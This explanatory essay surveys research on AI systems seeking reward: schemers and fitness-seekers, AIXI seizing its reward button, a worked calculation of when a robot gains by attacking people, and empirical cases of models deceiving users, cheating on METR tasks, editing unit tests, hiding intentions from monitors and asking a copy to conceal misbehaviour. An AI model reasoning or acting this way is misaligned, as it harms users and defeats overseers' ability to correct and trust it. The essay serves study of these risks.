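A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose training multiplies the strength of each motive by the reward it earns. Let $w_r$ and $w_k$ be the strengths of a motive to seek reward and a motive to do the task, and let $J_r$ and $J_k$ be the average rewards they earn per round. After $n$ rounds,

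$$\frac{w_r(n)}{w_k(n)}=\frac{w_r(0)}{w_k(0)}\left(\frac{J_r}{J_k}\right)^{n}.$$

If the task motive starts ten times as strong as the reward motive and both always earn the same reward, it stays ten times as strong. But if the presser makes mistakes, acting on the task motive might earn a press only 98% of the time, while acting on the reward motive always does. After 100 rounds the task motive is still slightly stronger, but after 200 the reward motive is nearly six times as strong. Real training doesn't maintain a set of separate competing motives, so this example only shows how a small, consistent advantage can add up.

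The task motive could also catch up by acquiring some bad habits. A robot that likes clean floors, and has learned to put rubbish where the presser is looking, might earn as many presses as one that cares only about presses. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post by an AI safety organization, allows for this in its "behavioral selection model". The model starts from a chain of causes: an action earns reward, the reward changes the system, and the changed system influences what happens when people deploy it. It then asks what a system could want, at any point along or beyond this chain, that would make training keep it. There are three main answers:

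- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or want to be the system that training keeps, or want something very close to these.
- **Schemers** want some later result that they can only bring about if training keeps them, so they earn reward as a means to it.
- **Kludges** have a mixture of motives from earlier in the chain, such as a liking for clean floors and a habit of working in view, which together earn about as much.

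All three can behave almost identically in training. Which one emerges then depends on what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors", whatever makes some motives easier for a network to learn and retain. In the simple model above, the starting ratio represents these priors.

Redwood gives one reason to expect fitness-seekers or schemers. Every training task may strengthen a single goal that applies everywhere, and Turner concedes much the same about varied training. A schemer also needs extra reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while it serves my long-term goal". If the exception never comes up in training, that reasoning may fade and leave a system that just seeks reward. Redwood thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. One way to make well-meaning systems competitive is "inoculation prompting", in which developers ask for reward hacking in the training prompt so that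 a model can do it without disobeying them.

### Accepting or refusing a free reward

The post also argues that reward is only one of several things a fitness-seeker might want. One system might want reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another might want the best return for the single action it is taking now. A third, an "influence-seeker", might want to remain in use, even if that means getting less reward.

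These systems can come apart when the reward is free. Suppose developers offer a system the maximum reward at once, in a sealed test, and tell it truthfully that they will retire it if it accepts:

| What the system wants | Why it earns presses in training | What it does with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rubbish in bins | Putting rubbish away usually brings presses | Refuses, because the rubbish would stay on the floor |
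| Reward on the current episode | Presses are what it wants | Accepts |
| To remain in use | Systems that earn presses stay in use | Refuses, because it would be retired |
| Some long-term result | It must stay in use to bring the result about | Refuses, because it would be retired |

A refusal would therefore be evidence that the system is not one kind of reward-seeker, but it would not show that the system has the values Turner describes. Redwood adds that a reward-seeker may not believe the offer. If developers train against the systems that accept, they risk producing influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to notice.

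### Habits and pursuit

Much of the 2026 dispute is about whether trained language models pursue reward or just have habits that reward trained into them. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* calls the two possibilities "flexible reward-pursuit" and "reward-instilled reflexes". Some coding assistants exaggerate how well their work has gone. When a user objects, the assistant readily agrees that this is unwelcome, then does it again. A system seeking the user's approval ought to stop, so the behaviour looks more like the habit of Adams's overtrained rats.

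A researcher who studies reward-seeking replied in the comments that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this sensitivity grew over one OpenAI training run, and Redwood Research has since described models that appear to exploit flaws in their tasks because doing so raises their score. The post's author already accepted the first finding, but maintains that the behaviour depends on context and that the habits are a separate phenomenon. The researcher considered this a much weaker claim than the post had seemed to make. One model could have both, acting from habit in everyday use and pursuing reward more deliberately where it expects a grade.

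Even clear evidence that a model pursues reward would leave open whether it values reward for itself or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, whatever its reason for wanting the grader's approval, so their definition covers both Redwood's reward-seekers and its schemers. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists whether such models are harder to align as an unsolved problem, and describes the case for expecting trouble as strongest for those that please their overseers now in order to do something else later.

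### When each side expects a system to seek the button

Turner, Byrnes and Gwern mostly describe different systems, so their predictions conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The table applies their arguments to four conditions. Gwern did not discuss a reward button, so his column is an inference from what he wrote about search. Turner's entry on continued learning is also an inference.

| Condition | Turner | Byrnes | Gwern |
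|---|---|---|---|
| The system can see the press | Not enough, unless thoughts about presses or reward already guide its actions | Makes the press an easy goal; with a hidden button he expects other dangerous goals | Matters little if the system can predict the reward in some other way |
| The system plans | Leads to the button if most of the work is a direct search for reward; otherwise planning helps it protect its existing values | Lets it pursue presses skilfully after experiencing only a few | Leads to the button if the model of the world includes it and taking it promises the most reward |
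| The system keeps learning | Strengthens whatever it is already doing, so values about the task can last | Weans it off substitutes that bring no reward, and hooks it on any that do | Corrects its estimates towards actual reward |
| The system has early access | Dangerous, because an accidental press reinforces itself | A few experienced presses are necessary, ideally once it understands the world; it need not touch the button | Unnecessary if it can predict what the button does |

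## What a system would do after taking control of the button

Suppose the apricot robot has put a brick on its reward button, and for now nobody can get into the room. The robot receives a reward of 1 at every step, which is the highest it can get. It might leave the brick where it is, or it might act against anyone who could take the brick away. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop, which could cause further trouble if it runs for a long time. Whether that trouble includes threats to people depends on how the agent values its future.

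### AIXI and its teachers

Much of the theory concerns AIXI, an idealized reward maximizer that Marcus Hutter defined in a series of papers and a 2005 book. In each cycle, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced all its observations and rewards so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit, and uses them to predict what would follow from every possible plan. Then it takes the first action of the best plan. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes this in one line:

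$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\left[r_k+\dots+r_m\right]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$ that runs on a universal computer $U$, and $m$ is AIXI's last cycle. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares AIXI to a chess computer that plays perfectly by checking every combination of moves. No real computer can evaluate the formula exactly.

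AIXI adds up all the reward it expects until cycle $m$, so a press in the distant future counts as much as a press now. Its programmers might press a button whenever it does something they like, hoping it will work out what they want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that AIXI would instead try to take control of the button, because that would earn more reward.

Hutter discusses the problem in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (pages 238–239) and, in nearly the same words, in a later chapter, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He writes that sufficiently intelligent agents may get more reward by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by threatening them". He doesn't think this is specific to AIXI, since anything more intelligent than people can manipulate them.

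Hutter then turns to cases with no people to manipulate, such as a robot whose reward is tied to its own survival. AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback, but he expects that it will probably resist because the hack is unlikely to help it survive longer. He compares this to most people avoiding hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. He predicts this restraint only for the direct hack. Where a person holds the button, he predicts manipulation or threats.

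### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines the direct hack more closely by placing a "delusion box" between the world and an agent modelled on AIXI. With each action, the agent can send the box a program that changes the inputs from the world before they reach the agent. The box represents any way an agent might alter its own inputs, including reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

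They compare four agents, which differ in what they maximize and how they weigh the future:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Whether it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward over a fixed number of future steps | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
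| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

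$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

if not before. An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

These agents can't die, so they risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the reinforcement-learning agent's code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. While its original code is intact, the agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, so its best policy is the same as that of a "survival agent", whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged.

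Ring and Orseau think this holds more widely, but they argue for it only in the special case. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also points out that their arguments about the box, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

A survival agent may be timid rather than aggressive. If some action seems to get its code deleted, it may never try that action again, even if the action has since become harmless. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might find a safe place to use the box by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and only the last of these clearly involves attacking anyone.

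They also find an important difference between the reinforcement-learning agent and a drug user. The agent can replace its reward without changing the rest of its input, so it can still see the world and reason about it. Hutter expected AIXI to resist hacking its reward because the hack would not help it survive, but this agent can hack its reward and look after itself as well. If so, Hutter's premise that AIXI values its long-term survival becomes a reason for the agent to guard the hacked signal.

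In 2012 Hutter still answered "likely no" to the question of whether AIXI would take drugs, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau and called many such questions essentially unexplored. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote, cites Ring and Orseau for the view that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking".

### From security to resources

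The case that such an agent would remain dangerous can be set out in six premises:

1. The agent adds up reward over a long future.
2. Something could interrupt its reward. People might switch it off or take back the button, for example.
3. No safeguard is perfect, so the agent's chance of keeping the button is always below 1.
4. More energy and equipment can always raise that chance a little.
5. The agent has no better use for them, because its reward is already at the maximum.
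6. People need some of the same resources.

If the premises are true, the agent will compete with people for resources, and a much more capable agent will probably win. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument in an article that The Decoder also published, concluding that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an outcome in which the agent leaves people no energy for growing food. The conclusion also depends on Cohen and colleagues' earlier premises about how the agent comes to seek control of its reward.

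The first premise is true of AIXI by definition, but it may be false of a trained system, which might have a short horizon or not plan for reward at all.

The system would have a reason to replace the people who press the button even if they were all friendly, because people fall asleep, change their minds and eventually die. *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, an online discussion, summarizes a 2011 argument by Daniel Dewey that a reward maximizer would replace the people who reward it with a more reliable mechanism. Such a mechanism could be as simple as a brick placed on the button.

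The third premise seems safe for any agent that reasons with probabilities, but it would matter little without the fifth. A shopkeeper could always buy a better lock, but stops because the money has other uses. An agent that already gets maximum reward at every step has no other use for its resources, so it can only try to make the reward last.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Taking over a power station may protect the robot against blackouts, but it also gives people a strong reason to attack the robot. More machines also mean more things that can break. Extra resources help the robot only if they remove more danger than getting them creates.

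### What a better chance is worth

Suppose the robot receives one unit of reward for each year it holds the button. At the end of each year, it has a 99% chance of keeping the button and otherwise loses it for good. With more guards and a spare power supply, the chance would be 99.9%. If $s$ is the yearly chance of keeping the button, then over $H$ years the robot can expect

$$1+s+s^2+\dots+s^{H-1}=\frac{1-s^H}{1-s}.$$

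The table gives the result for several horizons, and for an unlimited future in which the robot discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 a year. To make the improvement, the robot might have to give up some reward at the start, or make a move that could fail at once and lose it everything, such as an attack on the people outside. The last two columns show the most reward it should give up and the highest chance of failure it should accept, assuming it faces only one of the two.

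| Horizon | Expected reward at 99% | Expected reward at 99.9% | Most reward worth paying | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 9.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 100 years | 63 | 95 | 32 | 33% |
| 1,000 years | 100 | 632 | 532 | 84% |
| Unlimited, discount factor 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 7% |

If the improvement requires giving up one year's reward, a robot with a 100-year horizon should make it, but a robot with a 10-year horizon or a discount factor of 0.9 should not. With a 1,000-year horizon, the robot should accept an 84% risk that the attempt fails immediately, because with only a 99% chance of keeping the button each year, it would almost certainly lose the button early in that period.

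Further improvements are worth less. Over 100 years, going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds about 4 units, and going from there to 99.999% adds about 0.4. The gain never falls to zero, so a robot would always take extra security if it could do so without giving anything up or taking any risk. But at 99.9%, even perfect security would not be worth more than about a 5% risk of immediate failure.

A robot with a 100-year horizon and a fairly safe button should attack people only if it is very likely to win. Cohen and Hutter have in mind an agent so capable that its risk of losing would be tiny. For weaker systems, attacking people would often be riskier than leaving them alone.

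The example also assumes that danger is spread evenly over the years. Even a robot with a one-week horizon would expect to lose nearly all the reward it cares about if it thought somebody would remove the brick tomorrow. An agent that looked only five seconds ahead would ignore a meeting about switching it off, but it might still push away a hand reaching for the button.

### A satisfied system

One objection is that a system with everything it wants has no motive to do more. Olds's first rat at the lever went to sleep soon after the experimenter turned off the current, and did not try to keep him away from the switch.

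The rat probably had no idea that the switch mattered. A system that has only learned a habit of pressing its button may be just as harmless, and might not resist being unplugged. A planner like AIXI is different because it also values the reward it expects in the future, and values it no less when its current reward is already at the maximum.

A cap on reward might stop a system from seeking more, depending on what the designers cap. Ring and Orseau's agent can get at most 1 unit per step, but it can still gain by having more steps. Suppose instead that only the first 100 units count. Until the system has them, it has a reason to guard the button, though a weaker one, since it needs the button for only 100 more steps. Afterwards, nothing it does can increase the total, so it has no reason to keep control of the button or even to stay switched on.

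A cap on total reward fully works only if the robot is sure of its total. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its records are wrong and it has received only 90 units, ten short of the cap, then collecting ten more is worth an expected 0.1 units. That would not justify a damaging war, but it might be enough to keep the robot guarding the button. Designers might still include a cap so that the robot can be satiated.

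### Leaving with the button

Even a robot that seeks reward for the next thousand years may not need to stay near people. It could take the button, some solar panels and a few spare parts to a remote place where nobody has much reason to disturb it. If hiding were the safest option, it would be enough for a survival agent.

Leaving is attractive to the robot if it is safer than fighting. Suppose a remote site would give it a 99.9% chance of keeping the button each year. Over 100 years, it would have no reason to attack people unless the risk of the attack failing immediately was below about 5%. Over 1,000 years, the limit rises to about 37%, because the small yearly risk adds up.

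People could reduce the yearly risk further by leaving the robot alone. But they might later change their minds, or build another AI that wants the same materials. The robot would also have to obtain its panels and transport, which may bring it into conflict with people before it leaves. An agent that expects to win such a conflict easily may see no advantage in leaving, since people would remain a possible threat and their resources could make it safer.

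To leave, the robot must also be able to take what it values with it. It could take a reward number or a button, but if it wants a particular person to press the button, it would have to take that person too, and might have to kidnap them.

### Hardware that the agent does not model

An agent may guard its button but leave its own power cable unprotected. Ring and Orseau note that the usual theory puts agents "outside" their environment, which no real machine is. In AIXI's formula, the agent chooses the best action in every cycle until $m$, and the formula does not represent the possibility that somebody destroys the computer making those choices.

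AIXI could still come to expect zero reward after a cut cable, because some of the programs it considers would predict this. But it would need evidence, and an agent cannot learn from its own permanent shutdown. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter gives a similar example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops, with too little time to learn to recharge. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive.

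So the objection is sound for an agent that can learn about its hardware only from its own rewards, but weaker for one that has seen partial failures. If a brief power cut once stopped its reward, or a damaged arm slowed its work, it has some evidence that its hardware matters. It could also get evidence from other machines, and a system trained on human writing could have read that computers need electricity. It could protect the cable without any notion of a self, as long as it could predict that cutting the cable would end the reward.

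### When every action earns the maximum

The last objection applies to systems that keep learning from the signal they have taken over. Suppose the robot keeps updating its value estimates by temporal-difference learning. If the reward is always 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, its estimate for every situation it experiences approaches 10. It then values a locked door and an open door equally until someone walks through the open one, so it may lose the preferences that made it protect the button.

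With other learning methods, the system may keep its protective habits. In REINFORCE, learning stops once the baseline (the usual reward) is also 1, because the reward no longer differs from it. A robot that had already learned to lock the door might go on locking it.

Ring and Orseau's agent avoids the problem because it uses a fixed formula to calculate the consequences of each plan afresh, so a constant reward does not erase its preference for plans in which the reward continues. A learning system that can plan might also foresee this problem. It could switch off its own learning before it fixes the reward at 1, or arrange for the reward to drop whenever somebody opens the door.

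## Evidence from trained and deployed systems

Developers have trained many real language models on users' ratings, automatic tests and the judgements of other models, so researchers can check some of the early steps in the argument, such as whether a system learns to influence the person who rates it or to interfere with the program that scores it.

### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the test conversations. After each batch of conversations, they updated the model on its ratings and let the new version talk to more simulated users,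 repeating this until the ratings stopped improving.

| Conversation | What brought good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as steal or take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| A user asks for a flight booking, and the booking tool fails where they can't see it | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
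| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To play down the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. The training method includes no deliberate search for new strategies, so these replies first arose through random variation in the model's output. The same training made Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behave much worse.

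The four behaviours fall into more than one category. The simulated users in the political conversations did like agreement, so their ratings were accurate, but agreement was a bad criterion. That makes this behaviour specification gaming. The false booking confirmation gives the presser wrong information about something they can't check, which Everitt and colleagues would call input tampering. In the advice conversations, the model influences what the user does next, and so how they feel when they rate its later replies.

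Probably not every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues reran the first kind of conversation with a population in which only some users gave good ratings for encouragement. The model could see a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions left this out.

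Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. When 2% of users are gameable, a reviewer who reads 50 of these conversations at random has about a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user. On standard tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, a model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful replies, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

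The other remedy was a second language model that read each conversation and removed the harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter removed the lies but left the subtler replies, which still earned a thumbs-up, so the chatbot learned them without needing a plan to get around the filter. The presser who inspects the plate for wax apricots has the same problem.

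A model can behave this way without having good ratings as a goal. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when the user's description made that very hard to believe. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. The training had not included written reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect of rewarding the replies.

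The experiment also provides little evidence about long-term plans, because training covered only one or two replies at a time. Exploratory runs with up to ten replies were unstable and produced no more harm. No real people took part, but Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year in which Wen and colleagues did use real people and found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. Paid raters should be somewhat harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge its answer.

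### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Some evidence from real users came a few months later. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

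OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. On 2 May it gave a longer account. The update had combined changes to its use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of its data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change was the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

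Some invented numbers show how a new signal could do this without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by

$$0.2(1-w)-0.4w=0.2-0.6w.$$

The honest answer receives more reward when $w$ is below one third. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the scores each signal gives the two answers have not changed.

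OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". Its May account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's pre-release checks also failed. The new version did well on the company's automated tests, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of ordinary users tried it and liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. That response included thumbs-up ratings, so the company was checking the model with the same kind of button press that had helped to train it. Flattering answers that got a thumbs-up in training would probably get one in the trial too.

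In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions. In May, the company added that behaviour problems could now block a release even when user trials looked good, and that it would start testing for sycophancy before each release.

This was gaming, since the ratings reached OpenAI intact and many users apparently did like the answers. It might count as influence on the person pressing the button in cases where the model strengthened a user's doubts or anger and the user then rewarded it for agreeing. But training on ratings would produce the same behaviour in a model that had no information about the ratings, so the episode is not evidence that the model had reward as a goal.

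### Reading the tests and rewriting them

When a program does the scoring, there is nobody to flatter, and a model has to find the program's weaknesses. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, met this problem when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (This has nothing to do with how far ahead an agent counts reward. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time.) The model cheated so often that METR (2026) could not settle on an estimate:

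| What METR does with attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts makes the interval so wide because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

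METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

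Both examples are gaming, because the model learned what the scorer checked for and did not tamper with the scorer itself. They don't establish why the model did this. METR was measuring the model, not training it, so a high score brought no reward. The model could have been pursuing the score for its own sake or repeating a habit that had earned reward in training. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

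METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model that cheated much less, because that model might have learned to hide its cheating. In one incident that OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had a legal right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

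Two models trained by Redwood Research went further and learned to edit the files containing the tests that determined their reward. Højmark and colleagues describe how Redwood trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, two models whose weights are public, on programming tasks. A solution earned reward if it passed a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether code does what it should, and nobody checked how it had passed.

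Editing the tests is clearly reward function tampering, because the tests turned the models' work into a reward. One could object, as with the rats and their lever, that Redwood wanted its models to do this. Either way, the models had access to the test files during training, so they could have discovered the edit by chance.

Denison and colleagues tested in 2024 whether models would progress from sycophancy to reward tampering without such direct encouragement. According to Williams and colleagues, Denison's team used a carefully designed series of training tasks and found tampering only in very rare cases.

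In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand the evaluation's scorer. An agent could use that understanding to game the scorer or to tamper with it, and the finding doesn't imply that the agents wanted to keep controlling the scorer after the evaluation.

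None of these results, and none of the 2026 studies of how models reason about their graders, shows a system taking control of a human-operated reward channel in order to keep it. The chatbots that learned from simulated users influenced those users, but the users still controlled the rewards. Redwood's models changed the tests for their current task, and those tests had no further use once the task ended.

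This absence is only weak evidence about more capable systems. A chatbot whose training covers two replies has no future reward to protect and no way to reach the device that records its ratings. According to the arguments, only a system that plans far ahead and has a good chance of success would try to take control of the button, and no experiment has yet placed such a system where it could try.

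### Teaching a model not to cheat

One possible remedy is to teach a model not to cheat before training it in a setting that rewards cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of one of Redwood's models. They wrote a "constitution", a document that sets out how a model should behave, with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for America and for certain cheeses, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked.

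To learn the constitution, the model trained first on invented documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and finally on reward from a second model that judged how well the first followed them. Afterwards it nearly always chose the right cheese. Khursheed and colleagues then trained it on programming tasks in which cheating could earn reward.

The researchers measured cheating with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a solution can pass only by cheating or by treating the test as a special case. Without the constitution, the model's rate of cheating on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it during the programming training did not reduce the cheating. They did cheat less on a different set of short written tasks, so the constitution still had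 an effect where the new reward had not directly opposed it.

A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of these requests, compared with 60% for the models with the constitution. By the end, the two rates were about the same. A constitution without the rule against harm caused about as much delay, which suggests that the rule itself did not cause the delay.

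The models with the constitution did reason differently. They argued that their rules didn't cover the request before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". This resembles the excuses of the chatbots that learned from simulated users. After the training, the models seem to have kept the rules but looked for ways to argue around them. In the programming tasks, automatic monitors also caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with the constitution.

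These results come from one fairly small model and a short constitution, and a developer with more resources might do better. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here. The results show that rewarding a model for cheating can overcome what it was taught earlier. They don't show that a model wants the reward, because a habit of cheating on programming tests would explain the figures just as well.

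Monitoring a model's reasoning is another possible defence. In a 2025 study by Baker and others, cited by Khursheed and colleagues, monitors that read the model's reasoning caught far more cheating than monitors that had access only to its actions. But when the researchers trained the model to satisfy the monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions. METR praised OpenAI for not training against its models' reasoning, for much the same reason.

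Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that training on open reward hacking can increase misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting partly prevents this increase.

OpenAI ran some of the same tests on partly trained versions of its o3 model and found no such effect. But those versions had very rarely succeeded at hacking their training tasks, so there may have been little hacking to generalize from.

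### Models that reason about their graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about who or what will score the answer. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied how this reasoning changes during training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. They looked at a stretch of o3's training that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable.

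Metagaming became more common over this stretch. The model remarked that it might be in a safety test in 20.6% of such tests, up from 2%, although none of the training tasks were safety tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared in tests where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its surroundings more often for a grading program.

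In one test, the model read that a high score would prevent its release, so it could gain by doing badly on purpose. Its remarks about being evaluated became more common over training in this version, but not when it read that a low score would prevent its release. This reasoning therefore seems to depend on what the model stands to gain rather than being a fixed verbal habit.

Then o3 went through safety training. Its effect varied a great deal from one test to another:

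| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task that the model may falsely claim to have finished | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Questions on which a high score has bad consequences for the model | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| A log of measurements that the model may falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row may mean that the model learned to keep honest logs because it should, or that it learned what would pass the test and stopped writing about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

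Metagaming is not itself gaming or tampering. In some tests, the model reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started. Metagaming is also rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its employees and Codex, its programming assistant, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a later post about the same versions of o3, describes a test in which the user's request conflicts with what the grader rewards. The prompt instructs the model to give one kind of number, but elsewhere contains a hint that an odd number will earn the reward. A version from late in the capability training followed the hint more often than either an early version or the o3 that OpenAI released.

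The late version followed the hint whatever the prompt called the reward. When the hint was written in an almost unreadable programming language, the model decoded it by reasoning and still followed it. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt called doing so misaligned, or promised that people would review its reasoning every time. In some of those cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

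A reader argued in the comments that only a system that wants reward now, on the current task, would behave like this, because a schemer would not give itself away for so little gain. A co-author of the post replied that the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had no reason to expect bad consequences from getting caught. The co-author concluded that "we can't tell what it is", but doubted that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable of long tasks.

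### Changing what a model believes about its grader

What a model writes about its grader may not match how it then acts, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether their behaviour changed accordingly. They instilled each new belief by training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that took the belief for granted, because a model might disbelieve a claim in the prompt or recognize that it was being tested.

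Suppose the documents say that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, and the model starts to use them. It may be trying to please the grader. It may also have concluded that users probably like them too. To separate these, the researchers made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wants a feature $f$ and that somebody else, such as the users, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. With $R$ for how often the feature then appears, the measure is

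$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't})-R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

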